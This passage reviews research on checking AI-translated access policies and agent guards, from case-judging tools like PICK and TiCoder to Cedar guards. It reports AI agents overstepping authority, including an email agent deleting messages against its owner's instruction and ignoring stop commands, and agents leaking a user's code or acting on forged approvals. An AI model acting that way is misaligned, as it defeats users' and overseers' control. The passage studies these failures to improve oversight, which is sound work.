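An AI wrote a policy from each description, and the researchers checked it and treated it as the right answer. They changed it to make three wrong candidates: one that permitted more, one that permitted less, and one that permitted more in some ways and less in others. Some participants chose from a list of all four policies. Others judged cases, with or without the list in view.

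| Policy | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and legal documents | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Student grades | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

The asterisks mark results that differed significantly from choosing from the list. Only three of the six did, but all six were at least 14 percentage points higher, and a difference of that size can fail to reach significance with groups of 50.

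A similar experiment used regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of acceptable texts, such as valid dates. Even short ones can be very hard to read.

| Pattern | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's, with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
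| Calendar dates (no right candidate) | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Names of variables in a program | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The dates task is the most relevant to policy review, because every candidate pattern was wrong and participants had to notice. Of the 50 people who had only the list, 19 chose the same wrong pattern. Even among the 13 people in that group who regularly used regular expressions, none got both the dates and the a's and b's right.

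Judging cases may also have made people more willing to reject every candidate, which is right only when all of them are wrong. In the access-control experiment, where the right policy was always available, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely as the others to end up with no policy. Such false alarms would waste some of an organisation's time. But people who chose from the list more often ended up with a wrong policy that looked much like the right one, and an organisation might not notice that mistake for months.

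Seeing the list while judging cases did not significantly change accuracy in either experiment. In the regular expression experiment, 44 of the 50 people in each group that judged cases said that seeing the list was, or would have been, useful. Participants in the robot experiment also preferred a format that didn't help them.

The third experiment tested temporal logic with people who weren't expected to know it. They judged sequences of coloured lights against three descriptions, such as "Red is on in exactly one state", and never saw a formula. Their judgments led to the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic got the same problems right 43% and 44% of the time.

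The novices did significantly better on only one of the three problems. The comparison also favours them, because the trained people had to write their own formulas, while PICK's candidates always included a correct one. Prasad and colleagues conclude only that the novices were at most 10 percentage points worse than trained people overall, and the data support that. This is encouraging for policy owners who can't read code.

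### How a few wrong answers add up

Between 30% and 40% of the people who judged access-control cases still ended up with the wrong policy or no policy. Judging a case is easier than reading a policy, but people have to judge several, and they sometimes get one wrong. An access request can be confusing when someone has two roles, such as a teaching assistant who is also a student.

Every wrong answer counts against the right translation. If the person rejects a request that should go through, the right translation permits it and gets a downvote. If they accept a request that should fail, the right translation denies it and also gets a downvote. Suppose a person gets a share *e* of cases wrong, independently of each other. After *n* cases, the chance that the right translation has at least two downvotes is

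1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ − *ne*(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Share of cases judged wrongly | 8 cases, one downvote eliminates | 8 cases, two eliminate | 16 cases, two eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 49% |

Someone who judges nine cases in ten correctly could therefore lose the right translation about half the time after 16 cases. In the temporal-logic experiment, people who reached the right formula judged a median of 8, 14 or 16 cases, depending on the problem. The experiments required four upvotes before PICK could choose a candidate. Ordinary use requires only one, so it may take fewer cases.

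In early trials, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many participants ended up with no candidates left. Prasad and colleagues then raised the threshold to two downvotes. PICK also keeps all earlier answers on the screen so that people can spot inconsistent ones, though few participants changed any. A policy owner with more at stake might check more carefully, and could raise the threshold further.

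### Judging an outcome or supplying it

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested a similar idea on ordinary Python code. Their tool, TiCoder, shows the programmer a test, such as an input and a proposed result, and asks whether the test is right. It then removes every program that disagrees with the answer. To choose a test, it runs the possible tests on all the candidate programs and scores each one:

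score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group,

where one group of programs passes the test and the other fails it. A refund request that splits the shop's four candidates two against two scores 1, while one that splits them three against one scores 1/3. An even split is best because it removes half of the candidates whatever the answer.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks. Lahiri, who co-wrote the study, later described them as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. Each task had four faulty AI-written programs and a correct one that came with the exercise. The programmers did one task without TiCoder, one in which they marked two tests as right or wrong, and one in which they supplied the results themselves.

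| | No tests | Marked tests as right or wrong | Supplied the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the programs correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, although the study was small. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not significant. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced mental load. Accuracy rose partly because the programmers had fewer programs to examine, since correct answers about the tests left only three or four of the five. That is a benefit of the method, but the programmers didn't necessarily understand the remaining code any better.

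People seem to find it harder to supply a correct result than to recognise one. One task was to find the smallest whole number missing from a list, starting from 0. When TiCoder proposed 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the test agreed. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, people might have accepted that too.

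This matters less for access rules, because the only possible outcomes are "permit" and "deny". A tool can show the question "Should this refund go through?" without suggesting an answer, as PICK does. For a rule that calculates an amount, such as a benefit payment, the policy owner would have to either work out the figure or judge a proposed one that might mislead them.

A wrong answer also does more harm in TiCoder than in PICK, because it immediately removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a test they aren't sure about.

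Most of the improvement may come from the first question. In a separate test, software simulated a user who never made mistakes. On one set of programming exercises, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67% of the time with no questions, 82% after one and 84% after five. GPT-4 is now an old model and real users make mistakes, but the pattern suggests that even one or two well-chosen cases could be worth an owner's time.

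### Comparing the old version with the new one

Distinguishing examples are also useful when someone edits a policy already in service. Semantic differencing lists requests that the old version denied and the new one permits, or the reverse, whereas an ordinary file comparison shows only which lines changed.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, an early tool for this. In the main example, a university lets faculty assign students' grades and then adds teaching assistants to the policy. Assistants should be able to assign internal grades but not the official external ones. A careless edit gives them all the rights faculty have. Margrave lists eight changes that grant access, and four involve external grades. A reviewer who knows the edit wasn't meant to affect external grades should see that something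 is wrong, even if nobody wrote down a rule about it.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a similar tool for Cedar, which compares two sets of policies and reports whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or "incomparable", meaning that each permits something the other denies. In the example, a photo-sharing service has one long policy that lets owners view their own photos and lets anyone view image files that aren't private. A developer splits this into three shorter policies, one of which forbids access to private files. The new version reads well, but the tool reports that it is less permissive, because the new "forbid" overrides the owners' "permit" and they can no longer see their own private photos.

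The printed result in that example is only "Less Permissive" for viewing and commenting on photos. A developer could work out the reason, but a policy owner would need to see a case, such as a customer who can't open her own private photo. That label may reassure someone who worries mainly about leaks.

Suppose the shop asks an AI to correct the refund limit so that a refund of exactly $200 passes. A semantic comparison should then list only those refunds. If it also lists final-sale items, the AI has made a change that nobody asked for. The comparison wouldn't reveal that the code has always counted from the order date, because both versions do. A first translation has no old version to compare against, so a tool has to compare candidate translations with each other, as PICK does.

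AWS also runs this kind of analysis on its customers' cloud policies and warns them when a policy would open stored files to the public. The check doesn't need an earlier version of the policy to compare against, because very few owners want to make their files public by accident. But it can't find mistakes specific to one company's rules.

Prasad and colleagues say they know of no formal user study of semantic differencing tools. Their own experiments support the general idea, but it remains unclear how well people would spot four suspicious changes in a list of eight or a list of 80.

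### Explaining the code in plain language

The AI could instead explain in English what its code does. For the faulty refund code, the explanation might read, "Permit a refund if the customer ordered within the last 30 days and the amount is under $200, or if a manager approved it." A head of service who can't read code could check that sentence, but would still have to notice the word "ordered" and the missing mention of final-sale items. In the robot experiment, people did no better with English text than with formulas.

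Kaufman and Murali tested whether explanations help programmers judge assertions. They showed 86 programmers some assertions with no comment and others with a comment that was exact, left out a condition, added one, or did both. Comments brought no overall improvement, even when they were exact. Programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 63% with no comment. The researchers didn't report a significance test for that difference, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones.

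The incomplete comments also raised people's average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25, a small but significant difference. One such comment correctly said that a result must contain only shared elements in sorted order, but omitted the rule against repeats. Nothing in that comment is false, so a reader has no particular reason to distrust it. Language models leave out conditions when they translate policies, and they could do the same when they explain the code.

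People may also skip the explanation. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports that participants largely ignored the summaries an AI assistant wrote of its own edits and judged the code mainly by its output.

Judging code by its output makes some sense, since the output is what people wanted from the code, but the same study found that looking at the output wasn't always enough to tell whether the code was right. An access rule's output is a decision about a particular request, so reviewers who prefer outputs to summaries would need to see specific requests and the rule's decision on each.

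Some evidence is more favourable to plain-language descriptions. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which people with limited programming skills used them effectively to understand and fix AI-written code, especially when the descriptions explained jargon and showed what happened when the code ran. Its own study, of business users who analyse data, led to the more cautious conclusion that other displays may support more reliable judgments, such as one that splits a spreadsheet calculation into extra columns so that people can check each intermediate result.

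*Repair as Representational Work* (2026) describes another approach for spreadsheet users, in which the system turns generated code back into a predictable English instruction. Seeing what the system was about to do helped users, but they could also check the result in the spreadsheet straight away, whereas someone who approves an access rule may not see its effects until much later.

### English with an exact meaning

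Explanations in ordinary English can also be as ambiguous as the original policy. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes restating the request in a small artificial language that looks like English but gives every phrase one exact meaning. The user approves the restatement, and software then checks the AI's code against it.

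Their system, Astrogator, covers Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers from a central machine called the controller. A user might ask to move a file from one folder to another without saying whether the folders are on the controller or a remote machine. The restatement has to specify this: `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. A refund policy restated this way would have to specify whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, and the head of service could correct it if it was wrong.

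Councilman and colleagues also keep technical details out of the restatement, so that users don't approve something they only think they understand. It uses the everyday name of a software package, such as "numpy", and Astrogator looks up the name that each operating system uses. Similarly, a restated refund rule should use "final-sale item" and not "item_class = 7". Someone else would then have to check that the phrase leads to the right field, because the policy owner can't.

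The restatement can't cover everything, so Astrogator also identifies what the code requires or does that the restatement leaves out. For example, the code may work only if a certain user account exists. The user can then decide whether that is acceptable. This seems promising for policies, because a list with entries such as "refused transfers count towards the limit" would show the owner the choices the AI made.

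In a test on 1,260 AI-written programs, Astrogator accepted 83% of the correct ones and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 61 would have worked under an extra assumption that was false in the test. Astrogator listed these assumptions, but the test didn't include a person who could object to them.

The test shows that software can check code against a good restatement. The researchers wrote all the restatements by hand and ran no user study, so they didn't test whether a model can write a good restatement or whether a user would notice a bad one.

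### Linking the code to the policy

A reviewer can also be shown each sentence of the policy next to the code that came from it. There seem to be no user studies of this for policies, but *XSearch* (2026) tested something similar for code search. Participants read a description and chose the matching piece of code from five candidates. Some saw links between the ideas in the description and the lines of code that dealt with them. One group that saw these links chose correctly 85% of the time, more often than expert users who didn't see them.

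The links helped people notice details they might otherwise have skipped, such as whether code overwrites existing entries. But participants knew that exactly one of the five candidates was right, so they could compare them and look for the best match. A reviewer with a single translation has no alternatives to compare it with, and the translation may be wrong.

For the faulty refund code, the links might look like this:

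| Written policy | Linked code | What the reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| "within 30 days of delivery" | `days since order <= 30` | The dates differ, but the link may make the phrase look covered |
| "up to $200" | `amount < 200` | A careful reader may see that exactly $200 fails |
| "Larger refunds need a manager's approval" | `or a manager approved` | The words match, and the misplaced "or" is easy to miss |
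| "Final-sale items never qualify for a refund" | none | The gap is obvious |

Links between policy sentences and code should therefore be most useful for finding a sentence with no corresponding code, or code with no corresponding sentence. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study, programmers noticed this kind of gap. A reviewer would spot the misplaced "or" much more easily from an example of a refund approved 90 days after delivery than from a link.

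The same study suggests that showing such cases early would help. Participants thought an assertion was wrong in 29 instances. In 18 of these, they worked through an example that should fail, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a mistake. If an assertion looked right, they often had no reason to search for a counterexample. A tool that starts with cases doesn't depend on the reviewer already suspecting a mistake.

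### Mistakes that the cases don't reveal

PICK looks for requests where the candidates disagree, so it may not reveal a mistake that they all share. If all four refund candidates counted from the order date, the head of service could judge every distinguishing case correctly and still end up with a rule that refuses refunds on slow deliveries.

In the Astrogator test, one task was to copy a file to another folder on the remote machine, but the request didn't name the machine. Six models wrote ten programs each, and all 60 were wrong. Councilman and colleagues found that the models consistently copied the file from the controller instead. Comparing the programs with each other wouldn't have revealed this misreading. Astrogator accepted 49 of the 60 programs because they would have worked if the controller happened to hold a file with the right contents.

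A case can also omit the fact that matters. If no candidate mentions final-sale items, software that builds requests from the conditions in the code may omit whether an item was final sale. The head of service would then accept a $50 refund without knowing that the policy forbids it. To prevent this, the tool could take facts from the written policy as well as the code. PICK partly addresses the problem by asking the language model to suggest cases and letting users add their own.

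Cases that separate the candidates well don't always make sense to people. The date 10-10-2012 may distinguish two patterns, but unlike 22-04-2012, it doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. Software can also produce cases that never occur. Margrave at first flagged a problem in the university's policy because a person could be both a student and a faculty member, and the user had to add the assumption that nobody was both. If that assumption is wrong, the tool will miss a real problem.

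Prasad and colleagues argue that the number of cases an owner has to judge should stay manageable even for large policies, because each answer counts for or against every candidate. Each case also stays short however long the policy is, since the owner only decides whether one person may take one action on one file. But they tested only small policies. At eight cases per rule, an owner would have to judge 5,712 cases to cover all 714 sentences in the NGAC-IR test, or 600 to cover only the 75 that its automatic check flagged. Judging rules one at a time would also miss mistakes in how they combine, so the owner would need some cases for the policy as a whole.

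Finally, PICK works only with languages in which software can always determine whether two rules permit the same requests and, if they don't, produce an example of the difference. Cedar's designers built it with this kind of analysis in mind. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, doesn't qualify, because no program can determine for every pair of queries whether they always return the same results. Those results can also be long tables that are hard to judge by eye. Guard functions written in a general-purpose language such as Python can't always be compared either. A tool can still run test requests on several versions of a guard function, as TiCoder does, but even if it finds no difference, the versions may differ on a request it didn't try.

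## What changes when the result is an agent's instructions?

A policy is hardest to check when it becomes part of an agent's instructions, because its effect then depends on the model that reads it. Software can compare two versions of a Cedar rule because each permits a definite set of requests. Since an instruction doesn't define such a set, a reviewer can only run the agent many times and see what it does. Guard code avoids this problem, but it covers only the parts of a policy that a program can check.

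### Three places to put one rule

Suppose the shop wants its support agent to follow the rule that final-sale items never qualify for a refund. The shop could paste the rule into the agent's instructions, change the agent's tool permissions, or add guard code that looks up the item before each refund and stops the call if the item was final sale.

| | Instructions | Tool permissions | Guard code |
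|---|---|---|---|
| Where the meaning can change | When someone rewrites the policy, when the model interprets it, or when software shortens the conversation | When a rule with conditions becomes a plain yes or no | When someone translates the policy, or when the code looks up the wrong fact |
| Can a reviewer inspect it? | The words, but not what the model will do with them | Yes, it is usually a short list | Yes, by reading the code or judging cases |
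| Can software compare two versions exactly? | Only their wording | Yes | Yes in Cedar, but not always in Python |

Tool permissions are easy to inspect, but they are too coarse for most policies. An agent that has the refund tool can use it on a final-sale item, and an agent without the tool can't refund anything. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of policy tests for agents in which every violation involves a tool that the agent is allowed to use. A guard therefore has to check the details of the call to tell a violation from a permitted action.

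Permissions for broad kinds of action have the same weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven went too far. Spending money, sending information and deleting things each included both necessary and excessive actions, so allowing or blocking every action of any one of these kinds would have been wrong at least once.

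### The same words, different behaviour

An instruction can only make an agent more or less likely to go ahead with a given request. The probability also depends on the model, the software around it and the conversation so far.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 286 tasks with the same instructions. The agents exceeded their authority in 15.4% to 23.7% of runs, depending on the model. The agent software also affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.5% with OpenAI's software and 18.9% with Anthropic's. The study compared different models, not successive versions of one, but an update also replaces one model with another. An agent could therefore behave differently after an update even if the company hasn't changed a word of the instructions it approved.

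Testing can put an upper limit on how often an agent breaks a rule, but it takes many runs. If the agent breaks the rule with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. After 100 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 300 violations in 10,000 requests. This limit applies only to the model and the kind of request that the company tested.

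### Turning policy documents into guards

Several systems use a language model to turn policy documents into guards. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that writes guard code to run before each tool call. Langflow, a tool for building agents, offers such guards and lets users read, edit and approve the code before using it.

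Amazon's service for turning plain language into Cedar rules has more automatic checks. According to AWS, it generates candidate policies, validates them against a description of the agent's tools, and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions. A refund rule that wrongly counts from the order date could still pass these checks.

Software can measure such errors exactly if it has a trusted policy to compare against, but there isn't one when a policy is first translated. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that sends failed checks back to the model for correction. On 200 test cases, the system's policies were equivalent to the trusted ones 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

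In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) compared rules extracted by AI with rules extracted by people. Their pipeline splits a document into passages, has a language model fill in a form for each rule, and uses a second model to criticise and repair the result. They tested it on four documents, including parts of the EU AI Act and HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy.

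The pipeline produced at least one rule for 55% to 76% of the passages in which people had found rules, but the contents of the forms had an average similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Datla and colleagues say the AI's rules closely match the human ones, but these scores support that much better for finding the relevant passages than for recording what they require. As with exact-match scores, some of the mismatch could be harmless, but the recurring failures included dropped qualifiers and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall", which can change a rule's meaning.

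The researchers then added three of the HIPAA rules to a chatbot as checks on its answers. Across 60 prompts, many designed to get around the rules, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%. A language model judged each answer against the extracted rule, not the original law, so the result shows that the checks changed the chatbot's behaviour, but not that they enforced HIPAA correctly.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. Its guard checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, and agents running with the guard made no calls that the policy forbids. This is good evidence that the guard enforces the Lean policy, but the result could be the same if that policy mistranslated the original.

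### Guards that refuse the wrong things

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. In their system, a language model matches each policy sentence to conditions from a fixed list and to the tools those conditions should control. Ordinary software then rejects or repairs rules that can't work. The researchers tested the system on simulated airline and retail customer service.

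The software found structural faults in 29 of 79 candidate airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail ones (13%). In one retail case, a language model had turned a sensible sentence into a rule that required the agent to verify a customer's identity before using any tool. Because that included the tools that verify identity, the agent could never have started work.

Another rule passed all the structural checks although it reversed the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule against records of an agent that had run without guards. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations the agent had handled successfully.

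An organisation with records of past work could do the same with little effort, and the refused requests would be good cases to show the policy's owner. But this kind of replay finds only refusals of apparently good work, so it can reveal only rules that are too restrictive.

With the finished guards in place, far fewer of the agent's changes to records broke the policy:

| | Without guards | With guards |
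|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The agent used a fairly small model, so a stronger one would probably break fewer rules without guards. The counts also depend on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The researchers required a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover a group of changes the agent has announced, the airline rate without guards drops from 66.3% to 36.8%.

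Yu and colleagues measured violations using a separate set of rules they had written by hand. This is better than testing the guards against themselves, but the guards and the handwritten rules shared at least one misreading. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The guard refused at least four permitted upgrades. The handwritten rules had the same fault, so all 228 of the guard's refusals in the airline comparison counted as correct under them.

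Blocking more actions can also look like success when nobody counts how many of the blocked actions were legitimate. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of a medical agent through their generated Cedar policies. In one set of ordinary tasks, the policies blocked all 89 sessions in which the agent tried to change a record. Those blocks may have been correct, because the original benchmark had no safety policy, so the agent had no reason to ask for the confirmations that the new policy required. But the researchers didn't measure how much useful work their policies would allow.

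### The rule that an email agent seems to have lost

An agent can also break a rule that its instructions state correctly. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

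Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

Her explanation is plausible but not certain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed something. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later said it remembered her rule and had violated it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the rule. But a lost instruction doesn't explain why the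 agent kept going after she sent new messages telling it to stop.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a different model and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule.

The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Losing it made violations much more likely. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it survived (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

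To find the cause of a violation like this, an investigator needs to know what text the model had when it acted:

| What went wrong | The rule in the model's text | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation at set-up | Present but wrong | Compare the instructions with the written policy |
| Loss at run time | Missing | Look at a saved copy of the text the model had |
| Failure to follow the rule | Present and right | Compare the same copy with what the agent did |

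A reviewer who read Yue's instruction beforehand would have had no reason to object, and a short trial would not have revealed the problem either. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries kept about 90% of such rules when conversations were short, but fewer as conversations grew longer. Across their main tests of long conversations, the summarisers kept 17% on average.

Summaries may be especially likely to lose prohibitions because they focus on the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore continue the job competently after losing the instructions that limit what it may do.

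One remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after each summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a system that did this kept over 90% of the rules. A guard gives stronger protection because it runs outside the conversation. It could block the deletion of an email until it has a record of Yue's approval, regardless of what remains in the model's context. Someone would still have to decide whether approval for one email covers the next.

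### How much overstepping is misread policy?

The agents Zhang and colleagues tested exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, expanded 44 real cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software.

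In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name. The researchers deliberately left such actions possible, so the experiment tests instructions without a guard that blocks forbidden actions. Every task also contains something that tempts or confuses the agent, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

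Only some of the overstepping could come from misread instructions. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure came from malicious text, such as a forged approval. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures. If the 17.6% rate held across all 118 malicious-text tasks, those tasks would account for about 38% of the overstepping.

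That 62% is still a poor estimate of misreading, because it includes many other causes. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure, five of which come from the user's instructions or settings. Of those five, the two that fit misreading best are an instruction that doesn't say how far the task extends and a phrase with two plausible meanings. The other ordinary pressures include a tempting shortcut and an old instruction that no longer applies. The published results don't give a rate for each kind, so nobody can use them to calculate the share due to misreading.

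The study concerns the step after set-up, when a model acts on the instructions it was given. It does not measure mistranslation during set-up, because the agents received the users' instructions directly.

Asking the user might prevent some of these errors. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This doesn't prove that asking helped, since agents may ask more often in easier cases. The simulated user also always knew exactly what it wanted. And in 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked nothing until after its first unauthorised action.

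### What a guard leaves out

Guards can't fully replace instructions, because many rules have no exact test. For example, a shop's rule that support staff must be considerate is important but hard to turn into a condition on a refund. Datla and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each of the 427 rules they had extracted could be objectively passed or failed. It judged that 58.8% could, with the share ranging from 33.3% for the EU AI Act to 85.7% for HIPAA.

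The type of guard also limits what it can cover. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar policies can stop a tool call but not bad advice in conversation. Yu and colleagues' compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's 12. Of the 40 retail violations that remained under the guard, 21 came from two clauses missing from the compiled rules, one of which covers where a refund may go.

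Checking each action separately can miss violations that build up over several steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy. For example, two $150 refunds on one order could each pass the shop's $200 limit, even though they total $300. AWS designed Dogwood partly to enforce cumulative limits, but the translator must still detect that the policy needs one.

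A second model can also check each action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a checker that uses the whole conversation, which could help with rules that depend on what a customer said. But its judgments again depend on a model. When Yu and colleagues built a version of this checker, the agent completed 38.0% of airline tasks correctly in all five attempts. With a different model as the checker, it completed 16.0%.

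| | Guard code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Can cover | Actions and facts that software can identify | Almost anything the author can put into words |
| Best available check | Exact comparison in some languages, and cases with definite outcomes | Repeated trials |
| After a model update | The rule stays the same | Someone needs to repeat the trials |
| Main gap | Sentences that nobody could or did translate | Behaviour that the trials didn't include |

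A shop could combine the two approaches by putting the refund limit and the final-sale rule in a guard and keeping the whole policy in the instructions to guide the agent. It could also list the sentences that no guard enforces. The list would show the policy's owner which rules depend on the model's behaviour, and the shop could concentrate its repeated trials on those.
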